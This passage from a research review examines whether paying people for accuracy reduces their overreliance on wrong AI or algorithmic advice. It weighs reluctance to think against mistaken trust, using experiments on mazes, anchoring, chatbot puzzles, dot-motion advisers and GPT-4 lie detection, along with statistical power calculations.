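Camerer and Hogarth explain such differences by comparing thinking to production, with effort as labour and a person's knowledge and skills as capital. Extra effort achieves little without the right knowledge and skills. They describe a study by Libby and Lipe in which people read a list of 28 accounting controls, then either recalled as many as they could or tried to recognise them in a new list. People who earned more for correct answers recalled 12.0 items instead of 9.8, but recognised only 16.3 instead of 15.8. Searching one's memory for longer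 can bring back another item, but it helps less in deciding whether an item on the page is familiar.

The same distinction helps explain why pay reduced overreliance in the maze experiment but not in the ones using emissions figures or hotel reviews. Tracing a path through a maze takes only effort, while the other two tasks also require knowledge that a bonus does not supply.

Extra effort can also make decisions worse. Camerer and Hogarth report figures from the decision-rule experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, in which participants used grades to predict which students had won honours. The participants had a formula that was right 70% of the time, and the researchers warned them that it was hard to beat. Those without performance pay got 66% right, and those who earned 10 cents per trial got 63%.

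In the Nairobi experiment, Enke and colleagues estimate that an extra minute on a problem was associated with an increase in accuracy of only about one percentage point. They argue that most of these problems require a different way of looking at the question, which people do not find simply by working longer. They also think that the small effect of pay counts against rational inattention as an explanation of such biases. In Boyacı and colleagues' model of rational inattention, extra mental effort always brings more information. The students in Nairobi made more effort but learned very little from it, so the model may be better at describing their willingness to think than at describing what they gained from it.

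The students were also almost equally confident in their answers at both stake levels. Enke and colleagues suggest that the students partly realised that the extra work had not helped, or that they had been too confident from the start.

### Doubting an answer without having a better one

Studies of anchoring are the closest parallel to studies of advice. An anchor is a number that people consider before making an estimate, and it tends to pull their estimates towards it. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people gave higher estimates of the percentage of African countries in the United Nations after considering 65% than after considering 10%. Like advice, an anchor is a ready-made answer, and people have to decide how far to move away from it.

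The Nairobi experiment included an anchoring task. Each student calculated a number, either about 20 or about 80, from a digit of her phone number and her year of birth. She then estimated quantities such as the number of minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. With the smaller bonus, students with the high number gave estimates about 30 higher than those with the low number, so the number had roughly the influence of advice with a weight of 0.5. The larger bonus made students take 24% longer but did not reduce this influence.

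The belief-based explanation cannot easily account for this result, because the students could see that the number had nothing to do with the question. So people can stay close to an answer they are given even when they have no reason to trust it and a month's income depends on being right.

*When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (Epley and Gilovich, 2005) compared anchors that people supply for themselves with anchors that come from an experimenter. For example, someone asked when George Washington became president may start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and move to a later date. Financial incentives for accuracy led people to move further from their own anchors, but not from an experimenter's. Many researchers concluded that people do not make an effort to adjust away from a number that someone else has given them. If that were also true of algorithmic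 advice, bonuses would do little to reduce overreliance on numerical estimates.

Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, argued instead that paying for accuracy can have little average effect when people don't know which way to adjust. A person who starts from 1776 knows that the right answer is later. But a person who starts from 500,000 when estimating how many hairs a buffalo has may not know whether the answer is higher or lower. Suppose she guesses 520,000 and then learns that she will be paid for accuracy. She may worry that she moved in the wrong direction and go back towards 500,000, while someone else may move further away. Both have made an effort, but their changes cancel out in the average.

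Simmons and colleagues tested this idea in several experiments. The incentive to be accurate moved people further from the anchor only when they were certain which way to adjust, whether they or the experimenter had supplied the anchor. This may be why the large bonus had no effect on anchoring in Nairobi, since few students probably knew whether light takes more or less than 80 minutes to reach Jupiter.

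Another explanation of anchoring is that considering a number brings to mind facts that fit it. Simmons and colleagues argue that this can happen alongside deliberate adjustment. The same process could also limit how much effort helps with AI advice, if people who think harder about a recommendation mostly think of reasons it might be right.

Some of the evidence on adjustment is disputed. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, a page in an online record of replications, lists two attempts to repeat Epley and Gilovich's research, one that failed and one with mixed results. Both tested whether warning people about anchoring helps, and one also tested the effect of mental load, but neither tested the effect of money. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust from anchors in a single direction. These findings mainly challenge the account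 of how people adjust, and do not directly test whether pay works better when people know which direction to adjust.

If Simmons and colleagues are right, doubting the advice is not enough for a bonus to help people reject it when it is wrong. Suppose an AI recommends exit C in a maze with four exits. A participant thinks there is a 40% chance that C is right and a 20% chance for each of the others. She thinks the AI is probably wrong, but C is still her best choice. At a reward of $10, C is worth $4 to her on average and any other exit is worth $2. A larger reward widens this difference, so it gives her no reason to switch.

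To override the advice, she needs evidence that makes another exit more likely than C. If she finds a wall across the route to C, each of the other three exits has a one-in-three chance of being correct, and she will choose one of them. She has avoided overreliance, even though she will probably still be wrong. With only two exits, ruling out C would also have given her the right answer.

Numerical advice works in a similar way. If an algorithm estimates that a photograph shows 300 people and someone thinks that figure is as likely to be too high as too low, she has no reason to move away from it. If she notices that the algorithm counted reflections in a window, she knows she should go lower, and a bonus gives her a reason to work out by how much. If she has already made her own estimate, she could also move back towards it, but that helps only if she has some reason to trust it.

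People who can decline, as in the film experiments, can act on their doubts without having a better answer.

### Pay that people forget or misunderstand

A bonus can affect only people who know about it. Marcoccia and colleagues had more success getting people with AI advice to say "I don't know" after they began repeating the payment rule on every question, although they changed the confidence ratings at the same time.

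Students forgetting the bonus does not explain the small effects in Nairobi. Enke and colleagues reminded students of the bonus just before the first question, and about two-thirds later remembered the exact amount. The results for those students alone were very similar to the results for the whole group. Holstein and colleagues checked that participants understood how their pay worked, and excluded anyone who failed the check twice.

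People who know the size of a bonus may still misunderstand what they have to do to earn it. Ho and colleagues offered some proofreaders $1 for finding five errors and others $1 for finding 25% of the errors that other workers found. Since the article had 20 inserted errors, these targets were almost the same. But workers with the percentage target found 1.9 more errors, perhaps because they did not know how many there were and thought they needed more than five. When the target was 100%, the bonus had no significant effect, and some workers may have decided that they could not earn it.

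### Too few people to detect a modest effect

A bonus can also reduce overreliance without the experiment detecting it. Suppose people on flat pay follow wrong advice 70% of the time and a bonus reduces this to 60%. Each participant sees one wrong recommendation. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which statisticians call 80% power, and accept a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none. The number of people they need in each group is about

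(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.40) ÷ 0.10²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much answers vary by chance, and 0.10 is the effect, a fall of ten percentage points. The result is 354 people per group, or 708 in total. Detecting a fall of five points would take about four times as many people.

Most experiments show each person several wrong recommendations, which reduces the number of people needed. The reduction is smaller when people respond more consistently. If everyone either always follows wrong advice or never does, a second recommendation adds no information. The table gives the number of people needed per group at different levels of consistency, measured by the correlation between one person's responses to two wrong recommendations.

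| Wrong recommendations per person | Correlation of 0.1 | Correlation of 0.3 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 354 | 354 | 354 |
| 2 | 195 | 230 | 265 |
| 4 | 115 | 168 | 221 |
| 10 | 68 | 131 | 195 |

Holstein and colleagues had 60 people per group and about ten images with a wrong label. With a correlation of 0.3, they would have had 80% power to detect a fall of about 15 points from a starting rate of 70%. Their actual starting rate was 22%, where answers vary less, so they could have detected a fall of about 11 points. They observed smaller falls, of 7 and 9 points.

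Haduong and Smith's first hotel review experiment had even less power, since it analysed only 85 people across both pay groups. By contrast, Beck and colleagues had nearly 1,400 people in each pay group, and each person saw four wrong suggestions. On the same assumption, they could have detected a difference of less than 4 percentage points in the share of wrong suggestions accepted.

Small experiments can also exaggerate the effects they find. With 60 people per group and one wrong recommendation per person, the observed fall in acceptance must be at least about 17 points to reach statistical significance. If the true fall is ten points, every significant result in the right direction will overstate it by at least 70%.

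Testing the same people at both rates of pay requires fewer participants, because each person's general tendency to follow advice affects both results equally. With two wrong recommendations at each rate and a correlation of 0.3, about 124 people are enough to detect a fall in acceptance from 70% to 60%, compared with 460 in two separate groups. This helps explain how the maze experiment could find an effect with only 114 people.

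To find out whether pay changes how people treat advice or only makes them better at the task, researchers have to compare the effect of pay on people with advice and people without it, which requires four groups. Detecting a ten-point difference between those two effects takes about four times as many people as detecting a single ten-point effect. With six questions per person and a correlation of 0.3, that is roughly 1,180 people if answers vary as much as in the example above. Marcoccia and colleagues had 812 to 853 people in each of their experiments with stakes, far too few to reliably detect the differences of about 1 to 3 points that they estimated for declining to answer.

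## Do the results point to reluctance to think or to mistaken trust?

Experiments that vary only pay cannot separate reluctance to think from mistaken trust in an algorithm. To tell the two apart, researchers can record how long people take, whether they ask for advice or check it, and how confident they are. They can also compare how often people reject wrong and right advice, and ask how accurate people think the algorithm is. None of the completed experiments on pay recorded all of these measures.

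### Confidence in wrong answers

Confidence ratings are some of the best evidence of mistaken trust. In Marcoccia and colleagues' second film experiment, people with no money at stake rated their confidence at an average of 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it, although only about 10% of the answers given with the AI were correct. The ratings did not affect anyone's pay, so people who doubted the AI but did not want to think had no financial reason to say they were sure.

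Shaw and Nave found a smaller difference in their first puzzle experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory. Average confidence was 65.3% without a chatbot and 77.0% with one, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who happened to get more puzzles with wrong advice were not clearly less confident.

These ratings count against the idea that people knowingly accept advice that is probably wrong, but they do not rule out a milder reluctance to think. Someone can honestly report 80% confidence in an answer and still decide that resolving the remaining doubt is not worth five minutes' work.

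Stakes raised confidence by 8 points among people without the film AI, but confidence stayed about the same among people with it (75.9 without stakes, 73.5 with them). Stakes may still have led people to check the AI's answers. Checking should raise confidence when advice is usually right, but the film AI was nearly always wrong, so someone who checked its answer would often have found a mistake and might then have been less sure. The average also includes people who stopped asking the AI because they knew the answer, so rises and falls in confidence could have offset each other.

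### Time, requests and checking

People worked longer when the pay was higher, which is evidence of some reluctance to think. But the extra time often did little to improve accuracy, so reluctance cannot be the only reason they made mistakes.

In the film experiments, people asked for advice less often when money was at stake, even though asking took only a click. If everyone had thought the AI was more accurate than they were, higher stakes would have given them no reason to ask less. Some people must therefore have preferred their own judgment, or another source, on at least a few questions. Still, people asked for advice on most questions even when money was at stake.

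There is very little direct evidence on checking. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record it, so they cannot say whether stakes made people more vigilant. Shaw and Nave provide indirect evidence by reporting what happened after people consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer.

| Response to wrong advice | All three experiments | With bonus and feedback | With a 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|---|
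| Followed it | 73.2% | 57.9% | About 80% |
| Rejected it and answered correctly | 19.7% | 37.1% | 6.2% |
| Rejected it and answered wrongly | 7.1% | About 5% | 13.8% |

When participants received a bonus and feedback, about 88% of their rejections of the chatbot's advice led to a correct answer, compared with about 74% across all three experiments. People who merely distrusted the chatbot would have had no better answer to give, so most of those who rejected its advice had probably solved the puzzle. The feedback, rather than the bonus, may have led them to solve it.

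The last column comes from an experiment with 485 people, about half of whom had 30 seconds per puzzle. A time limit makes thinking more costly, so the effort-based explanation predicts more acceptance of wrong advice. The limit certainly made the puzzles harder, since accuracy without the chatbot fell from 46.9% to 32.6%. But among people who consulted the chatbot, the share of wrong advice they followed was 74.6% without the limit and 72.3% with it. (The table's figure is higher because Shaw and Nave calculated it separately, from responses they could sort into the three rows.)

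This result seems to contradict the effort-based explanation, but some people may have run out of time before they could enter the chatbot's answer. People also followed right advice less often (67.4% of the time, down from 80.3%), which fits that possibility. The experiment therefore does not clearly show that making thinking harder increased acceptance, but it could have missed an increase.

### Who follows wrong advice?

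After participants had finished the puzzles, Shaw and Nave measured three traits. They measured trust in AI with a three-question survey, and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, with a two-minute test. The third trait was need for cognition, the tendency to engage in and enjoy effortful thinking.

These traits correspond roughly to the three quantities in the checking model. People with more trust probably expect fewer errors, people with a high need for cognition probably find checking less of an effort, and people with high fluid intelligence are more likely to catch an error if they look for one.

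The table gives odds ratios for a person one standard deviation above average on each trait. A ratio of 2 means the odds of the outcome are twice those for an average person, and 0.5 means they are half. An asterisk marks a result that could easily be due to chance.

| Outcome | Trust in AI | Need for cognition | Fluid intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted the chatbot (first experiment) | 1.64 | 0.65 | 0.70* |
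| Followed wrong advice (first experiment) | 3.47 | 0.74* | 0.23 |
| Followed any advice (second experiment) | 2.51 | 0.84* | 1.09* |
| Followed wrong advice instead of correcting it (all three) | 4.36 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

The ratios in the third row were converted from published log-odds. Shaw and Nave also report how each trait changed the gap in accuracy between puzzles with right advice and puzzles with wrong advice. Across the three experiments, the odds ratio for this gap was 2.81 times as large for people with more trust, 0.83 times for those with a higher need for cognition, and 0.69 times for those with higher fluid intelligence.

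Some of these effects are large. If an average person follows 80% of wrong advice, someone with more trust would follow about 93% and someone with higher fluid intelligence about 48%, based on the ratios from the first experiment.

In the second experiment, trust was the only clear predictor of following advice, but that result combines right and wrong advice. More intelligent people may follow more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice, and these effects could cancel out. The result is therefore weak evidence that intelligence doesn't protect people from accepting wrong advice.

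Trust had the largest ratio in the bottom row, but this does not show that mistaken trust matters more than reluctance. The trust survey asked about AI, while the need for cognition survey asked about thinking in general, so trust was already more likely to predict how people would use a chatbot. People who had just copied several answers may also have reported more trust to justify what they had done. But the traits were only weakly correlated in the first experiment, so trust in AI is not the same thing as a dislike of thinking.

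Neither explanation includes fluid intelligence. A person can be willing to think and suspicious of the chatbot, and still be unable to solve the puzzle.

### When people know how accurate the adviser is

Telling people how accurate an adviser is should reduce the effect of mistaken beliefs on the results. *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration* (Introzzi, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Milano-Bicocca, reports two experiments that did this while varying the stakes.

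Introzzi first measured each participant's accuracy and confidence, then used a program to generate two artificial advisers based on these measurements. One was about as accurate as the participant. The other was 20 percentage points more accurate, and its confidence was a better guide to when it was right.

Participants watched moving dots for half a second and judged which direction most were moving. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true direction. Participants rated their confidence, saw the adviser's answer and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. Before each block of trials, they saw a screen comparing their past accuracy and confidence with the adviser's. After each trial, they learned the correct direction.

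At high stakes, participants earned €20 for a correct final answer and lost €10 for a wrong one. At low stakes, the amounts were €1 and €0.50. In the first experiment, with 44 people, the stakes changed from trial to trial, and participants saw them only after giving their first answer. In the second, with 55 people, the stakes changed only between blocks.

| | First experiment: low → high stakes | First experiment: equal → better adviser | Second experiment: low → high stakes | Second experiment: equal → better adviser |
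|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.41 → 0.42 | 0.35 → 0.49 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.34 → 0.43 |
| Closeness to the ideal weight | 0.67 → 0.69 | 0.66 → 0.70 | 0.65 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.64 |
| Final accuracy | 50.0% → 49.6% | 44.5% → 55.4% | 54.1% → 55.3% | 50.0% → 59.3% |
| Final confidence | 58.0 → 56.0 | 57.1 → 57.0 | 66.4 → 65.9 | 65.7 → 66.6 |
| Seconds on the final answer | 3.56 → 4.31 | 3.78 → 4.10 | 3.51 → 3.68 | 3.50 → 3.68 |

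The second row compares the weight people gave the advice with the weight a statistical model recommended on that trial, given everything the participant knew. A score of 1 means the two weights match.

Higher stakes made people take longer in both experiments, by about a fifth in the first and a twentieth in the second. In the first experiment, they also lowered confidence slightly. They had no clear effect on weight of advice or accuracy in either experiment. In a combined analysis of the two, higher stakes brought people closer to the ideal weight, but only by about 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1.

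Introzzi concludes that an adviser's competence matters more than the stakes. The accuracy figures exaggerate the contrast, because better advice would have improved final answers even if people had treated both advisers alike. Weight of advice, a fairer measure of people's response, rose by 0.14 and 0.09 with the better adviser and by 0.01 or less with higher stakes. People therefore responded much more to information about accuracy, and to their experience of it, than to money.

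The stakes were also smaller than they looked. Introzzi paid participants their average result over the high-stakes trials plus their average over the low-stakes trials. The second experiment had 78 trials at each level, so one more correct answer raised a participant's pay by about 38 cents at high stakes and 2 cents at low stakes. That is similar to the difference in the maze experiment, where a correct answer earned 50 cents or 1 cent.

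Pay reduced overreliance in the maze task but barely changed the use of advice in the dot task, perhaps because the maze stayed on the screen while the dots vanished before the advice appeared. Participants in the dot task could spend longer deciding how to combine their answer with the advice, but they could not look again to see which was better. The dot experiments are therefore good evidence that paying for accuracy does little to improve how people weigh advice, but they do not test whether pay can overcome a reluctance to check it.

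Participants also estimated the adviser's accuracy after each block. Introzzi's analyses of stakes do not use those estimates, so they do not show whether people who misjudged the adviser responded differently to money.

### Telling people that the AI is bad at the task

The most direct test of mistaken trust is to correct people's beliefs without changing their pay. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, did this with transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American television show from the 1950s. In each episode, three contestants claimed to be the same person, and two were lying. Participants earned money for identifying the honest one.

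Participants read five transcripts and made a guess for each, then saw guesses from the language model GPT-4 and could keep their own or switch. GPT-4 had been right on 74 of 132 transcripts, or 56%. The researchers selected from these transcripts to create advisers that were right on one, two or three of the five. Only some participants learned their adviser's accuracy.

People who had the worst adviser without knowing it ended up significantly less accurate than they had been alone. Those who learned that it was right only 20% of the time relied on it less and avoided this drop in accuracy. The best adviser improved people's accuracy, and they relied on it about equally, whether or not they knew that it was right 60% of the time.

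Stating an adviser's accuracy made people rely on it less only when the figure was low. This suggests that they had expected the adviser to be more accurate and that the figure corrected this. If stating any figure had simply made people cautious, they would have relied less on the best adviser too.

Reluctance to make an effort can explain less here than in the maze or puzzle experiments, because participants had already made their own guess and keeping it was as easy as switching. Some may have skipped rereading the transcript to save effort, but they could have done so and still kept their own guess.

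Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked participants how accurate they expected the AI to be. They conclude that undue reliance on the poor advisers was "entirely driven" by expectations that exceeded the AI's performance. The experiment strongly supports the claim that expectations mattered, but "entirely" overstates the result. Everyone earned money for correct guesses, so the experiment does not show how changing the pay would have affected reliance.

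The participants' trust in GPT-4 was mistaken only for this selection of transcripts. GPT-4 scored 56% on the full set, while people working alone did slightly better than the 33% expected from guessing. Someone who expected GPT-4's usual accuracy had good reason to switch to its answer.

### Beliefs that people bring with them

People have opinions about which advisers are good even when they haven't been told how accurate those advisers are. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, studied these opinions in a laboratory experiment with students at Osaka University. The students read fake news articles that mixed human writing with text from GPT-2, an older language model, and estimated what proportion was human-written. They then received an estimate from ChatGPT or from other students and could revise their own.

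Students gave more weight to ChatGPT's estimates than to their peers', which helped them because ChatGPT's estimates were better. In a later experiment, students also gave more weight to linguistic experts than to peers. The experts had less influence than ChatGPT did in the main experiment, but more than ChatGPT did in the later one. Fu and Hanaki suggest that students' beliefs about AI had changed over time, though the groups could have differed in other ways.

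Fu and Hanaki analysed separately whether students used the advice and how far they moved towards it. Students' prior beliefs about the source predicted both. When the advice was far from their first estimate, students were more likely to use it, but those who did gave it less weight. Surprising advice seems to have prompted students to revise their estimates without fully accepting it.

These results link beliefs to reliance, but Fu and Hanaki did not assign the beliefs at random, so students who trusted ChatGPT may also have differed in how much they enjoyed the task or how good they were at it. When the researchers moved the questionnaire on beliefs from after the task to before it, students' answers did not change significantly. That makes it somewhat less likely that surveys given after a task, such as Shaw and Nave's, mainly measure people's attempts to justify their choices.

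### Accountability without a bonus

People may also try harder because they will have to answer for their mistakes. Marcoccia and colleagues compare their stakes with those in an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000). In that experiment, holding users of an automated aid accountable for accuracy reduced overreliance and commission errors, which occur when people follow an aid's recommendation despite evidence against it. Skitka and colleagues emphasised vigilance as the reason.

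This fits the effort-based explanation. If evidence against the recommendation is already available, as in a maze, a person who looks harder has a good chance of finding it. Accountability would help less if there was nothing more to look at, as with the moving dots.

The result does not rule out mistaken trust. Someone who thinks an aid makes few errors may not check it for a few cents, but may check it to avoid the embarrassment of missing an error. Accountability could then reduce errors without changing that person's opinion of the aid. Accountability is also hard to compare with a bonus, because the experiment did not measure embarrassment in money, and embarrassment may have mattered much more to people than the sums in most studies of AI advice.

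### Does AI change willingness or belief?

Marcoccia and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from their film experiments, in which stakes made people with the AI more accurate and somewhat more willing to decline. They argue that people can use their own judgment when motivated, and that AI therefore changes "willingness, not capacity".

Their data show that people had not lost all capacity to judge for themselves, since some resisted the advice when they had money at stake. But this does not show that everyone else could have done so. Even with stakes, people with the AI were much less accurate than people without it, and some may have been unable to recognise the wrong answers.

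The conclusion also doesn't account for how confident people were in an answer. Confident people have little reason to decline, even if they are willing to admit ignorance. The AI could have stopped people from declining by raising their confidence, without making them less willing to decline when unsure.

The effect of stakes does not show which explanation is right either. A penalty could have led people to think harder about advice they already doubted. It could also have made them trust the advice less, if they took it as a hint that the questions were tricky and the AI might be wrong. Both would have reduced the number of requests and raised accuracy.

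Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that future research needs to establish whether people stop declining because they trust the AI, because a ready answer makes it easier to commit, or because a fluent answer suppresses the feeling of doubt. Their results are compatible with all three explanations, so "willingness" is too narrow a description of what changed.

### What can the maze experiment say about trust?

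Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust in the AI constant across both rates of pay, so a difference in trust is unlikely to explain why people followed wrong advice less often when paid 50 cents a maze than when paid 1 cent.

But keeping trust constant while testing another factor does not show that trust has no effect. The maze participants trusted the AI to some degree, and that trust may explain much of the wrong advice they still accepted at 50 cents.

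Mistaken trust cannot be the whole explanation, because people with roughly the same beliefs behaved differently when the pay changed. The experiment does not show how much overreliance would fall if people trusted the AI less, or whether the bonus would have worked if they had trusted it more.

### How trust and reluctance can reinforce each other

The two explanations are compatible. A person may dislike checking and also believe that errors are rare, so checking seems a waste of effort. Marcoccia and colleagues, citing a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), write that people scrutinise automated aids less as their trust grows. If both explanations hold, trust affects behaviour partly by changing how much effort seems worthwhile.

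Reluctance to think can also create mistaken trust. Suppose an AI is wrong in 20 out of 100 cases. A person checks only 10 of its answers and catches 80% of the errors among them, so she finds 1.6 errors on average. If she assumes that all the answers she did not check were right, she will estimate the AI's error rate at 1.6%. If she counts only the answers she checked, she will estimate it at 16%, much closer to the true 20%.

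The difference strongly affects whether further checking seems worthwhile. The table gives her break-even stake in the checking model if each check costs her 5 cents of effort.

| How she estimates the error rate | Estimate | Break-even stake |
|---|---|---|
| Treats unchecked answers as right | 1.6% | $3.91 |
| Counts only checked answers | 16% | 39 cents |
| Knows the true rate | 20% | 31 cents |

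At a stake of $1, the first estimate leads her to stop checking. She then finds no more errors, which seems to confirm that the AI is reliable. Feedback on every answer would correct that impression by showing her the errors she had not looked for. The maze participants had such feedback during training, and Shaw and Nave gave it alongside the bonus. Both groups therefore had better evidence about errors than people who rarely learn whether an AI was right.

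Under the mixed account, the same person skips the check because she expects to find no error. This also fits Shaw and Nave's experiments, where people who trusted AI followed more wrong advice and people who enjoyed thinking resisted it. But that pattern would also appear if some people were only trusting and others only reluctant to think.

If that is correct, telling people how often an AI is wrong should make them more responsive to pay, as long as they can check its answers. The Milano-Bicocca experiments combined accurate information with higher stakes, but gave people no way to check the answers. In the lie-detection experiment, people could reread the transcripts, but the researchers varied only the information, not the pay.
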